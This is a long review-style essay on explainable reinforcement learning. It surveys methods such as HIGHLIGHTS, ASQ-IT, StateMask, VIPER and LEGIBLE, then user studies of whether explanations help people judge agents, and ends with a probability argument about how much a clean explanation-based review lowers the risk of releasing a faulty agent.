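The program summarizes an agent's behavior by finding the states with the largest gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. A large gap means that, by the agent's estimates, the choice of action will greatly affect its future reward. The program keeps a short list of these states and cuts a clip around each one, so that the reviewer can see what led up to the decision and what followed. In the experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states, taken from 50 simulated games.

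The table applies the formula to an invented driving agent.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry ahead, oncoming car close | Follow: 100 | Overtake: −700 | 800 |
| Cyclist swerves in front | Brake: 90 | Keep speed: −210 | 300 |
| Empty road | Keep speed: 150 | Brake: 135 | 15 |
| School bus stopped with red lights flashing | Drive past: 145 | Stop: 137 | 8 |

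A summary with room for two clips would show the car waiting behind the lorry and braking for the cyclist, both good decisions. It would leave out the car's wrong decision at the school bus, because the agent's predicted loss from stopping there is only 8 points.

Suppose the designers meant to subtract 500 points for passing a stopped school bus, but a programming error kept the agent from ever receiving this penalty. The correct value of driving past would be 145 − 500 = −355. Stopping would then be the best action, the gap would be 492, and the bus would rank second in the summary. Because of the error, the agent drives past the bus and the reviewer doesn't see this in the summary.

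Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. That would not help if all the agents had trained with the same error.

These summaries can help people tell which agent plays better. The researchers trained three agents on a version of Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, then asked 40 people to watch summaries of two agents at a time and pick the better player. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the recording. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the two agents that differed most in skill, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

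A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a variant that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. This prevents all five clips from showing nearly the same escape from a ghost. The variant helped people tell the two weakest agents apart, which was the hardest comparison. But people's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary was enough because they don't know what it left out.

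Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) does for text summaries. However, *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can produce similar summaries even if one is far worse overall, as long as they act alike in the states with the largest Q-value gaps. It proposes showing the states where two agents disagree, which a developer could use to compare a new release with the old one. If the old car stopped for school buses and the new one drives past, that counts as a disagreement, however small the gap in the new agent's Q-values. The developer would still need a way to choose among possibly thousands of disagreements.

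### Searching for a planted fault

HIGHLIGHTS uses a formula to choose clips, while *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets the reviewer ask for particular ones. An expert first defines yes-or-no descriptions, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". The reviewer then uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, a reviewer might ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with the car behind another car throughout.

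The program turns the request into a formula in temporal logic, and then into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and tracks how much of the description it has matched. The automaton runs forwards through the recordings until it reaches the end of a match, and a reversed version then runs backwards to find the start. The search took about 0.2 seconds in the team's tests.

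The menus for a simulated highway allow 30,000 different requests, but people who tried them wanted to ask about the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, which the menus didn't cover. The program also searches only existing recordings, so a request for a situation the agent never met in simulation returns nothing.

To test whether ASQ-IT helps people locate faults, the team built a car with two policies. One drove normally, and the other took over and tried to hit other vehicles when the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for this trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

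The students began with a different faulty car, whose trigger they had to pick from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users worked through the options and found it. The HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't choose what to watch, and mostly went by which option appeared most often. Everyone then watched two clips of the colliding car, suggested possible triggers, tested them with their tool, and settled on one answer. The exact trigger earned 3 points, or 2 if it was one of several guesses, and a partly correct answer earned 1.

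| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before testing their guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. If the same five people would have found the trigger with either tool, randomly assigning all 13 participants to the two groups would put at least four of those five in the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time.

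The participants' changes of mind are more informative. Four of the five ASQ-IT users who thought of the right trigger at some point confirmed it, while three of the four HIGHLIGHTS users who had thought of it gave it up for a vaguer answer. They had no way to call up clips to test it. One of them, who watched 108 clips, said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Users also complained that the clips concentrated on moments close to a crash and didn't always include the trigger. The formula makes this likely, because the gap between Q-values tends to be largest just before a crash, when the fault is already under way.

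The experiment favoured ASQ-IT in one respect, since users could specify the fault's trigger by combining two menu items. If the trigger had been the car's speed, no request could have isolated it. The researchers also told participants what the fault was, so the results don't show that either tool helps people notice a fault they haven't been told about. Amitai and colleagues suggest using HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then ASQ-IT for a closer look.

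### Finding the steps that decide a game

An agent may lose a game because of a mistake it made long before the end. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looks for the steps that decided the result. It trains a model on many recorded games to predict each result from what happened in the game. The model turns every time step into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products, so a large weight marks a step that matters to the prediction. The method needs no access to the agent's network or Q-values.

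To repair the agent, the team replayed each lost game up to the critical steps and tried random actions there, ten times per game. If the agent went on to win, they stored the states and the new actions in a table. The repaired agent takes its action from the table when it reaches a stored state and otherwise follows its old policy. Its win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker, and 1.21 in a contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper. When the team used a rival method to pick the critical steps, the Pong agent's win rate fell by 3.66 points, because the table replaced too many actions that had been fine.

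*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds critical steps by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. It trains a second network, called a mask, to do this at as many steps as possible without changing the agent's average total reward. In Pong, the mask can randomize the paddle's movements while the ball is moving away, but not as the ball comes back. The critical steps are those where the mask keeps the agent's own action.

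The researchers checked this by forcing agents to act at random during the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most critical. In Pong, this cut the win rate by 84.9 points when StateMask chose the steps and by 63.0 points when EDGE did. Most of the 41 survey participants also preferred StateMask, but the survey asked which explanation best matched their intuition, so it measured how plausible the explanations seemed.

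To repair an agent, StateMask replays a game to the start of the critical steps and trains the agent further from there. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for each method of choosing the steps.

| Game | Retraining from EDGE's steps | Retraining from StateMask's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +2.40 |
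| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.00 | +0.47 |

These gains are small, at most about two extra wins in 100 games. EDGE's gain in You-Shall-Not-Pass is also far below the 2.91 points that Guo and colleagues reported with their own repair, so the benefit depends heavily on how developers use the critical steps.

Extra training might help an agent a little whichever steps it starts from, so Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, compared starting from critical steps with starting from random ones, and found that the critical ones worked better. They also found that StateMask's repair can overfit, because the agent practises only from critical states. RICE mixes these with ordinary starting states and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. It improved agents more than StateMask's repair did in tests that included a driving simulator.

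RICE also simplifies the mask's training in a way that could hide serious faults. It assumes that a random action is, on average, no better than the agent's own action in any state. The mask is then trained only to keep the reward as high as possible, with a bonus for every action it replaces. But if a car always drives past stopped school buses, and a random action would make it stop half the time, the random action is better. The mask will learn to replace the agent's action, so the step will count as unimportant. The original StateMask avoids this because it treats any change in the reward, including an improvement, as a sign of importance. Cheng and colleagues had tested a version that maximised the reward, and found it less faithful for poorly trained agents. RICE's explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's in its own tests, but an average over many steps could hide one such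 state.

The repairs in all three papers run automatically, without anyone having to understand why the agent lost, so they don't quite match the argument's fourth premise. StateMask leaves for future work the task of turning critical states into strategies that people can follow.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A developer who wants to read the policy itself can train a surrogate to imitate it. VIPER, a well-known method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, produces a decision tree. The tree consists of questions, such as "Is the gap ahead less than 20 metres?", and the answers lead to an action.

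Training the tree only on the network's recorded decisions is not enough, because the tree's small errors take it into states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. It also gives more weight to states with a large gap in value between the network's best and worst actions, the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses.

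Trees are much easier to verify than networks. The VIPER team proved that one of its trees never loses a simplified version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole stably balanced on a moving cart. These trees performed as well as the networks they copied. A proof about a tree covers the released agent only if the developer releases the tree itself. If the developer releases the network and uses the tree only to explain it, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation.

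Suppose a decision tree agrees with a driving network in 9,900 of 10,000 recorded states, and 50 of the 10,000 contain a stopped school bus. The tree has the rule "if the vehicle ahead is stationary, stop". This rule describes the network well except when the stationary vehicle is a school bus, which the network drives past.

| States | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| School bus stopped ahead | 50 | 0% |
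| All others | 9,950 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 99% |

A reviewer who reads the tree will conclude that the car stops for school buses. A tree that was right about every bus and wrong in 100 trivial cases would also score 99% overall, so the reviewer can't tell from the score which kind of tree this is.

VIPER's weighting does not solve the problem, because the weights come from the network's own Q-values. With the gaps in the earlier table, a state with a school bus has a weight of 8 and one with an oncoming car has a weight of 800, so 100 mistakes about school buses count as much as one about an oncoming car. A developer can measure agreement separately for each kind of situation, but must first think to treat school buses as a separate kind.

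### Turning rules into tests

Rules taken from a policy can also help developers test it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that starts with rules describing part of an agent's behaviour. In Pac-Man, one such rule is not to go north if there is no food that way and a wall blocks the path. A person then supplies facts about the game, such as that Pac-Man's maze works the same way in every direction, so the rule should also hold for east, south and west. The program runs the agent again and enforces the extended rules. If the score rises significantly, the agent had failed to apply its own rule in every direction.

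In this method, the rules come from the agent, so the developer only needs to know which situations are alike and doesn't have to specify the right action for any state. For highway driving, the researchers extended rules about one nearby vehicle to the others, and applied rules about moving left to moving right as well.

They compared the extended rules with random rules of similar length. The table shows how often each kind exposed a weakness. It also shows the agent's original average score, its average score with the most helpful rules enforced together, and its average score after twice as much training without any rules.

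| Setting | Extended rules | Random rules | Original score | With rules | After double training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Fast highway | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Pac-Man, full-size maze | 16% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |

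Across six versions of Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extended rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of the random ones. But in three of the five driving settings, a larger share of the random rule sets did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their facts about driving may not describe those settings well. One possible reason is that the standard highway game rewards the agent for keeping to the right, so left and right are not interchangeable. The 5% in the first row is weak evidence of a fault, because the team's significance test could flag that share of harmless rule sets by chance.

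The evidence for repair is stronger. Enforcing the helpful rules raised the average score in all 11 settings. The score rose by 20% to 52% in Pac-Man and quadrupled on the fast highway. Training for twice as long helped much less, and it didn't help at all in most of the Pac-Man mazes.

LEGIBLE discards any rule that applies less than 1% of the time, so it would discard a rule about the 50 bus states in 10,000. A developer could still cover those states by specifying that a stopped school bus calls for the same action as a stopped car, which extends a common rule to a rare case. But LEGIBLE would report the weakness only if making the car stop for buses raised the score, which would require the simulator to penalise driving past them and to contain enough buses for the difference to show.

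### Expressing a behaviour as a number

Some faults are visible only across many decisions. A self-driving car might change lanes 40 times an hour, safely gaining a few metres each time. Any single change could be explained satisfactorily by saying that the next lane was clear and the car ahead was slow. A passenger would still want to know why the car changes lanes so often. The reason may be that the designers set no penalty for changing lanes, which nobody would learn from studying a single change.

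Rachum and colleagues, who imagined the music service with a fondness for "The Final Countdown", propose turning such a pattern into a number computed from the policy. They call the number a behaviour measure, m(π), and it is higher the more strongly the policy π shows the behaviour. To measure tailgating, a developer collects observations in which the car is close behind another vehicle, and averages the probability that it does not slow down:

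m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

Here o is one of the collected observations. If the car would slow down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three of them, m is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

The question "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "Why is m as high as 0.4?" Because the observations stay fixed, the developer can calculate how m responds to a small change in each of the network's weights, and could use this to trace the behaviour back to training. Say that m rises by 0.2 for each unit added to one weight and falls by 0.1 for each unit added to another. If a training experience added 0.3 to the first and 0.1 to the second, it changed m by about

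0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05

so it encouraged tailgating. Adding up these effects might show when the habit arose and what the experiences behind it had in common. The *D'BEAST* replays answered a similar question exactly for a table of Q-values, while this method would give an approximate answer for a neural network. It would count only the immediate effect of each experience, not how the changed agent then went on to collect different experiences.

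Rachum and colleagues also outline how to adapt two other methods, one that measures how much each input contributes to a behaviour and one that finds the smallest change to the policy that would alter that behaviour. They have not built any of these explainers, but they provide the formulation, BXRL, and a fast driving simulator called HighJax in which other researchers can try it. In their demonstration, an agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right, but later sped up and crashed more often. The team built a measure of this behaviour from six situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later, and tracked it through training. They explained the change by looking at the rewards, where the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

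The result also depends on which observations the developer collects. One agent may pull out to overtake when it is 20 metres behind a slower car, and another at 10 metres. A developer who collects observations only at 20 metres would wrongly conclude that the second agent hardly ever overtakes.

Even without an explainer, developers could compute a set of such measures for every new release and look for sudden changes. Before putting its August 2025 release on the road, Waymo might have detected a rise in a measure of how readily its cars drive past a stopped school bus. The company would first have had to collect observations of stopped school buses.

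## Whether explanations help people predict and judge an agent

Most explanations of an agent are useful only if somebody reads them and draws the right conclusion. Researchers have tested whether people do this, mostly with volunteers recruited online and agents that play Pac-Man.

### Feeling informed and being right

An explanation might make people feel that they understand an agent better. It might also help them predict its next action more accurately, identify its goal more often, or make better decisions about it, such as which of two agents to use or how to repair a faulty one.

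A person's rating of their own understanding, such as 4 out of 5, can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can score the other three outcomes. They check a predicted action by running the policy in the same state, a choice between two agents by having both play many games and comparing the results, and a repair by testing whether the fault is gone.

Researchers usually grade participants' answers about an agent's goal against the reward the agent was trained on. For the CoinRun agents, this would mark the correct answer, "it goes right", as wrong.

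Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, urge researchers to evaluate explanations with scored tasks. They say researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. Scored tasks have drawbacks too. It is easy to check whether someone predicted an agent's next action, but the action may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. The test also can't be used for explanations that mention the next action.

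Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation, to show how well people do without one. They would still collect ratings, because an explanation that leaves people confident and wrong may be worse than none. User studies of any kind are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues note that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study.

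### Predicting the next move

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) had 81 people predict whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid carried a penalty, but participants didn't know which. After the first prediction, the program chose the dangerous shape to make that prediction wrong, so everyone had to change their mind about the agent.

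One group then read a sentence explaining that the other route would take the agent past hazards such as "dangerous blue obstacles". To generate such sentences, the team trains a separate predictor for each source of reward alongside the agent, then compares the predictors' outputs along the agent's route and the route the user expected. The other groups saw a heat map of the agent's values, the average Q-value of each route, or only the correct answer.

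| Explanation | People | Next two predictions both right |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence naming the danger | 21 | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values | 21 | 66.7% |
| Heat map | 19 | 63.2% |
| None | 20 | 55.0% |

Participants who guessed would get both predictions right 25% of the time, so even those without an explanation seem to have learned from the answers. Those given the sentence did significantly better than those given no explanation, but their lead over those given the Q-values or the heat map could be due to chance. The task also suited the sentence well, because participants mainly had to work out which shape was dangerous, and the sentence contained that information.

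In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of agents, such as robots on a search-and-rescue mission. Each robot records only the order of its own tasks, so it may be impossible to tell whether one robot finished task B before two others finished task C. The researchers' explanations make this uncertainty explicit. One might state that task A must come before task C and that task B may need to.

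The researchers compared these explanations with those from a single-agent method applied to each robot separately. Twenty-one people used both kinds and answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations. This was true for questions about when the robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. In a separate study, 20 people used two kinds of summary of the team's plans and averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new kind and 3.1 with the old.

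These are good results for the new method, but neither study tested people without an explanation. The older method can omit conditions that involve several robots and can add irrelevant ones, so it may be worse than a plain recording. Participants also rated the two kinds of summary about equally on six of seven qualities, even though the researchers had told them how many questions they got right.

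### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

For their 2025 goal-identification study, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and the third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. The team included this goal to see whether people can spot behaviour that makes no sense to them, as a developer looking for a fault might have to.

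One hundred adults in North America and the UK took part. Each question showed them a position from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked them to pick the agent's goal from the four options. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
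|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps (from Temporal Reward Decomposition) | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

("Confident" combines the answers people marked as confident and very confident.)

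Only the video helped with all four goals. People guessing at random would usually have scored between about 21% and 29%, and the scores for the sentence and the saliency map fell within that range. The reward forecast scored above it overall, but mostly because of one goal. The agent whose goal was to lose a life was the only one whose forecast rewards were negative, so people could identify it by the minus signs. They identified this agent correctly 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time.

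The next-action sentence also did well for one goal, survival, which people correctly identified 46.5% of the time. But people picked survival in 144 of the 400 answers. Someone who picked it that often regardless of the agent would be right 36% of the time when survival was the goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

Individual scores show the same gap. A person who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least three of the four questions right. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three right, compared with 9 for the reward forecast, 8 for the sentence and 5 for the saliency map. Still, the video often misled people about the agent that ate dots. After watching it, 46 thought the agent was after pills and ghosts, and 41 thought it was after dots.

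People were often confident when they were wrong. With the saliency map, they felt confident about nearly half their answers, and about three-quarters of those were wrong. With the next-action sentence, only 21% of their "very confident" answers were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

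People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video, though it led to far fewer correct answers. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it came second for accuracy. A company that chooses an explanation tool by asking its staff which seems clearest could easily pick one that doesn't work.

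Some participants found the instructions confusing, and the survey had no attention checks. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals badly, which makes a goal harder to recognise. These problems probably lowered all the scores, but they don't explain why the video did so much better than the saliency map, since the same people judged the same agents with both.

The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent, but the argument's fourth premise requires explanations to reveal more than recordings and test scores do. This study had no group that watched ordinary recordings, so it can't show whether the recording helped because the program picked a relevant moment or because people could watch the agent play.

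### Why the saliency maps led people to the same wrong goals

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People tended to think that the agent eating dots and the agent trying to survive were both after pills and ghosts, and that the agent after pills and ghosts was trying to survive. For the agent trying to lose a life, 37 of the 100 answers were "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25.

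Towers and colleagues suggest a reason but did not test it. A saliency map reveals a goal only if the network relies on the same objects that people associate with that goal. The map doesn't show what the agent uses an object for, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Someone who sees the dots marked may conclude that the agent is trying to eat them, even if the network uses them to locate the corridors.

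Shared mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they are harder to notice. Reviewers who guess at random will probably disagree, so the team can tell that the explanation isn't working. The team gets no such warning when all the reviewers misread the map in the same way, and adding more reviewers only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. In this case, reviewers would tend to conclude that an agent trying to get itself killed was doing the most ordinary thing in the game.

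### Earlier studies with Pac-Man agents

Two earlier studies tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities and then choose the better agent. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people short clips of three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The clips showed either random moments or moments that a version of HIGHLIGHTS ranked as important, and half the participants saw them with saliency maps overlaid. Participants named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and lost points for wrong answers. They then compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play for them.

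| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Without maps, people did significantly better on both tasks with the HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones. Adding maps made no statistically significant difference on either task. Most people who had the maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers, and some complained that the green highlighting didn't help.

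In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) instead tried counterfactual states, which are game screens redrawn by a generative network. Suppose there is a ghost on the screen and the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. If it takes that path when the screen is redrawn without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

The researchers analysed answers from 81 people, who tried to name the most important object for each of three agents. People without explanations got 0.8 out of 3 right on average. Those with an older counterfactual method got 1.18, and those with the new method got 1.65. But the explanations didn't help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. People with the new explanations were no more satisfied than those without any.

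Huber and colleagues think that choosing an agent also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that the longest survivor will score most. Similarly, an explanation may show a reviewer that a self-driving car prioritizes speed over keeping its lane, but the reviewer still has to work out whether that makes the car dangerous.

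The improvement from 0.8 to 1.65 may also be exaggerated. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the redrawn screens, gave nonsensical answers or finished too quickly. This left 23 of about 30 people in the group with the new method and all 30 in the group without explanations, so the first group may have been more careful on average. The explanations were also often wrong, since only 46% to 59% of the redrawn screens produced the intended action in separate tests on these agents. People may have learned from them anyway because the right objects changed, but a single screen would often mislead a developer who relied on it.

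### Showing what the car would have done instead

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested explanations of how a simulated car drives on a highway. The method, COViz, shows the car's actual path next to the path it would have taken after its second-best action. To produce the second path, the program forces that action once and then lets the policy drive for a few more steps.

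The team trained three agents with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. People watched four scenes per agent and answered questions about which of two rewards carried more weight for that agent. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one kind of explanation, while the 49 people in the second study saw three kinds.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
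|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

Combining reward decomposition with COViz clearly worked best. Reward decomposition shows the expected reward from speed or a lane change, and COViz shows what each choice leads to on the road. If all the questions offered a choice between two rewards, like the example Amitai and colleagues give, guessing would get half of them right, and only the combination did better than that. Amitai and colleagues, however, describe each method alone as better than guessing.

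People did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". In the first study, people who saw only clips gave the fewest correct answers but the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance.

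### Passengers who hear the wrong reason

A passenger in an automated car has to decide whether to trust it, but doesn't need to find its faults. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied how wrong explanations affect that trust. They made videos of a simulated car responding to events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another driver cutting in, and added a spoken and written explanation. Each scene had three versions, in which the car drove identically and correctly but the explanation differed. The first explanation was accurate, the second described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and the third was wrong about both.

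The 232 participants each rated 27 videos. Wrong explanations made them less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanation. They also rated the car's driving ability lower, even though the driving hadn't changed. The effect was larger when the explanation contained more errors or the situation seemed more dangerous.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for whether people would choose to rely on the car. These were 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with the smaller error and 1.60 with the larger one. The underlying question had only two answers, so if 1 stands for nobody and 10 for everybody, about 29%, 16% and 7% of the answers favoured relying on the car. Most people were therefore reluctant to rely on it even when it drove well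 and its explanations were accurate.

This reaction is partly reasonable, because a car that wrongly announces a left turn may have a fault that will affect its driving later. But the errors in this study were easy to notice, because participants could see the road and watched every scene three times with different explanations. A passenger who hears a plausible wrong reason once may never notice the error. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts mostly failed to catch wrong explanations and believed the system.

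The participants also only watched videos, so the results show what people say they would do, not what they do in a moving car. Their average age was 23.6, and many were students. The study didn't test what happens when a reassuring explanation accompanies bad driving, which is the case that matters most for safety.

People who might have to take over from a self-driving car may not prefer the explanation that helps them drive most safely. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers heard what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. They drove most safely when they heard both, but preferred to hear only the reason.

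### From volunteers to engineers

Whether an explanation helps depends heavily on the task. Redrawn screens helped people name the object that mattered to an agent but didn't help them choose between agents. Puri and colleagues found that SARFA's maps helped chess players solve puzzles. However, the maps didn't help people identify the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same method will help a developer find a fault.

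The participants were also rarely people who would decide whether to release an agent. Most were members of the public who had only a few minutes to learn an unfamiliar kind of explanation. The median participant in the goal-identification study finished the whole survey in about 14 minutes. An engineer could spend days with the same tool, run the agent again and look through the code to check a suspicion.

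Experience with AI may help. In the 2021 study of clips and saliency maps, 17 of the people who compared agents had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Among these 17, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips with maps chose the better agent 2.5 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the clips without maps. Each group had only four or five people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

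In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy game players to predict what would happen next in a simple war game, sometimes with a diagram of how the numbers of different units affect one another. With the diagram, the players got all eight predictions right. Without it, they had scores for the importance of each feature and could look back at earlier states, and they got four of eight right. If the 16 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The diagrams also took some learning. One player couldn't make sense of two types of unit that each reduced the other's numbers until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off.

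In one respect, engineers would have a harder task than participants in the goal-identification study, who chose from a list of four goals that always included the right one. The developers of the CoinRun agents would have had to come up with possible goals themselves, and they probably would not have thought of "run to the right". The studies may therefore overestimate how often anyone would discover a goal that nobody suspected, though they may also underestimate what a trained engineer can do with an explanation.

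The agents were also small. The highway car in the COViz studies received 25 numbers describing the traffic and chose among five actions. A real car's cameras deliver millions of pixel values at a time, and its software may combine several learned models with hand-written rules. If people can barely use an explanation of the small agent, they are unlikely to find one easier to use for a real car.

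None of these studies asked people to repair an agent, and few studies ask them to find a fault. The small ASQ-IT experiment did, but its participants knew what kind of fault to look for. A more direct test would give engineers a mix of sound agents and agents with hidden faults, so that rejecting every agent would not earn a perfect score. Half the engineers would get recordings and test scores, and the other half would also get explanations. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound agents it wrongly rejected.

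## What an explanation can add to the decision to release

Without the results of such a test, developers who cannot verify an agent can easily conclude that they should explain it, as if an explanation could replace the missing proof.

An explanation can reveal a fault in an agent because a single example is enough to show that the fault exists. Once Delfosse and colleagues saw a Pong agent following its opponent's paddle, they knew what to test and what to repair. To show that no fault remained, they would have had to account for every situation the agent might meet, which neither testing nor proof can yet do. An explanation may also leave out a fault.

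### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 20% of candidate agents have a serious fault. A team studies explanations of each agent, catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but half is not a pessimistic guess, since only half of the ASQ-IT users found the planted fault's exact trigger, even though they knew what kind of fault to look for. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents.

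| | Alarm | Clean review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sound agents | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a fault | 56% | 12% | 20% |

The probability that an agent has a serious fault rises from 20% to about 56% after an alarm and falls to about 12% after a clean review.

More teams could review the agents that passed. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two clean reviews would leave a 7% chance of a fault, and three would leave 4%. But people who study the same misleading explanation tend to make the same mistake, as many did with the Ms. Pacman saliency maps. If every team made the same mistakes, extra reviews would leave the chance at 12%. For a single clean review to reduce the chance of a fault to one in 1,000, the team would have to catch 99.6% of faulty agents.

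A team may also overestimate the share of faults it catches. If it believes it catches 95%, it will estimate a 1.4% chance that a fault remains after a clean review, when the true chance is 12%.

### The same odds for a game and a car

Whether a 12% chance is acceptable depends on what a fault would cost. Releasing the agent makes sense if the expected loss from a fault is smaller than the cost of holding the agent back, which means

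chance of a fault < cost of waiting / cost of a fault

Suppose a serious fault in a game's new enemy would cost the studio $20,000 in complaints and refunds before a patch goes out the next day, while postponing the launch would cost $100,000. The studio should release the enemy even after an alarm, because the expected loss from releasing it is about $11,000. For a robotaxi company, a serious fault might do $100 million of harm, while running the old software for another month might cost $1 million. The new software is then worth releasing only if the chance of a fault is below 1%, but that chance is still 12% after a clean review.

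So the result of the review changes neither decision. It would change one only if the break-even chance lay between 12% and 56%. Both companies can still benefit by repairing the faults they find. If they correct every fault they catch and introduce no new ones, the share of faulty agents falls from 20% to 10%. That reduction is a good reason to study explanations during development, but the robotaxi company needs other evidence before it releases the software.

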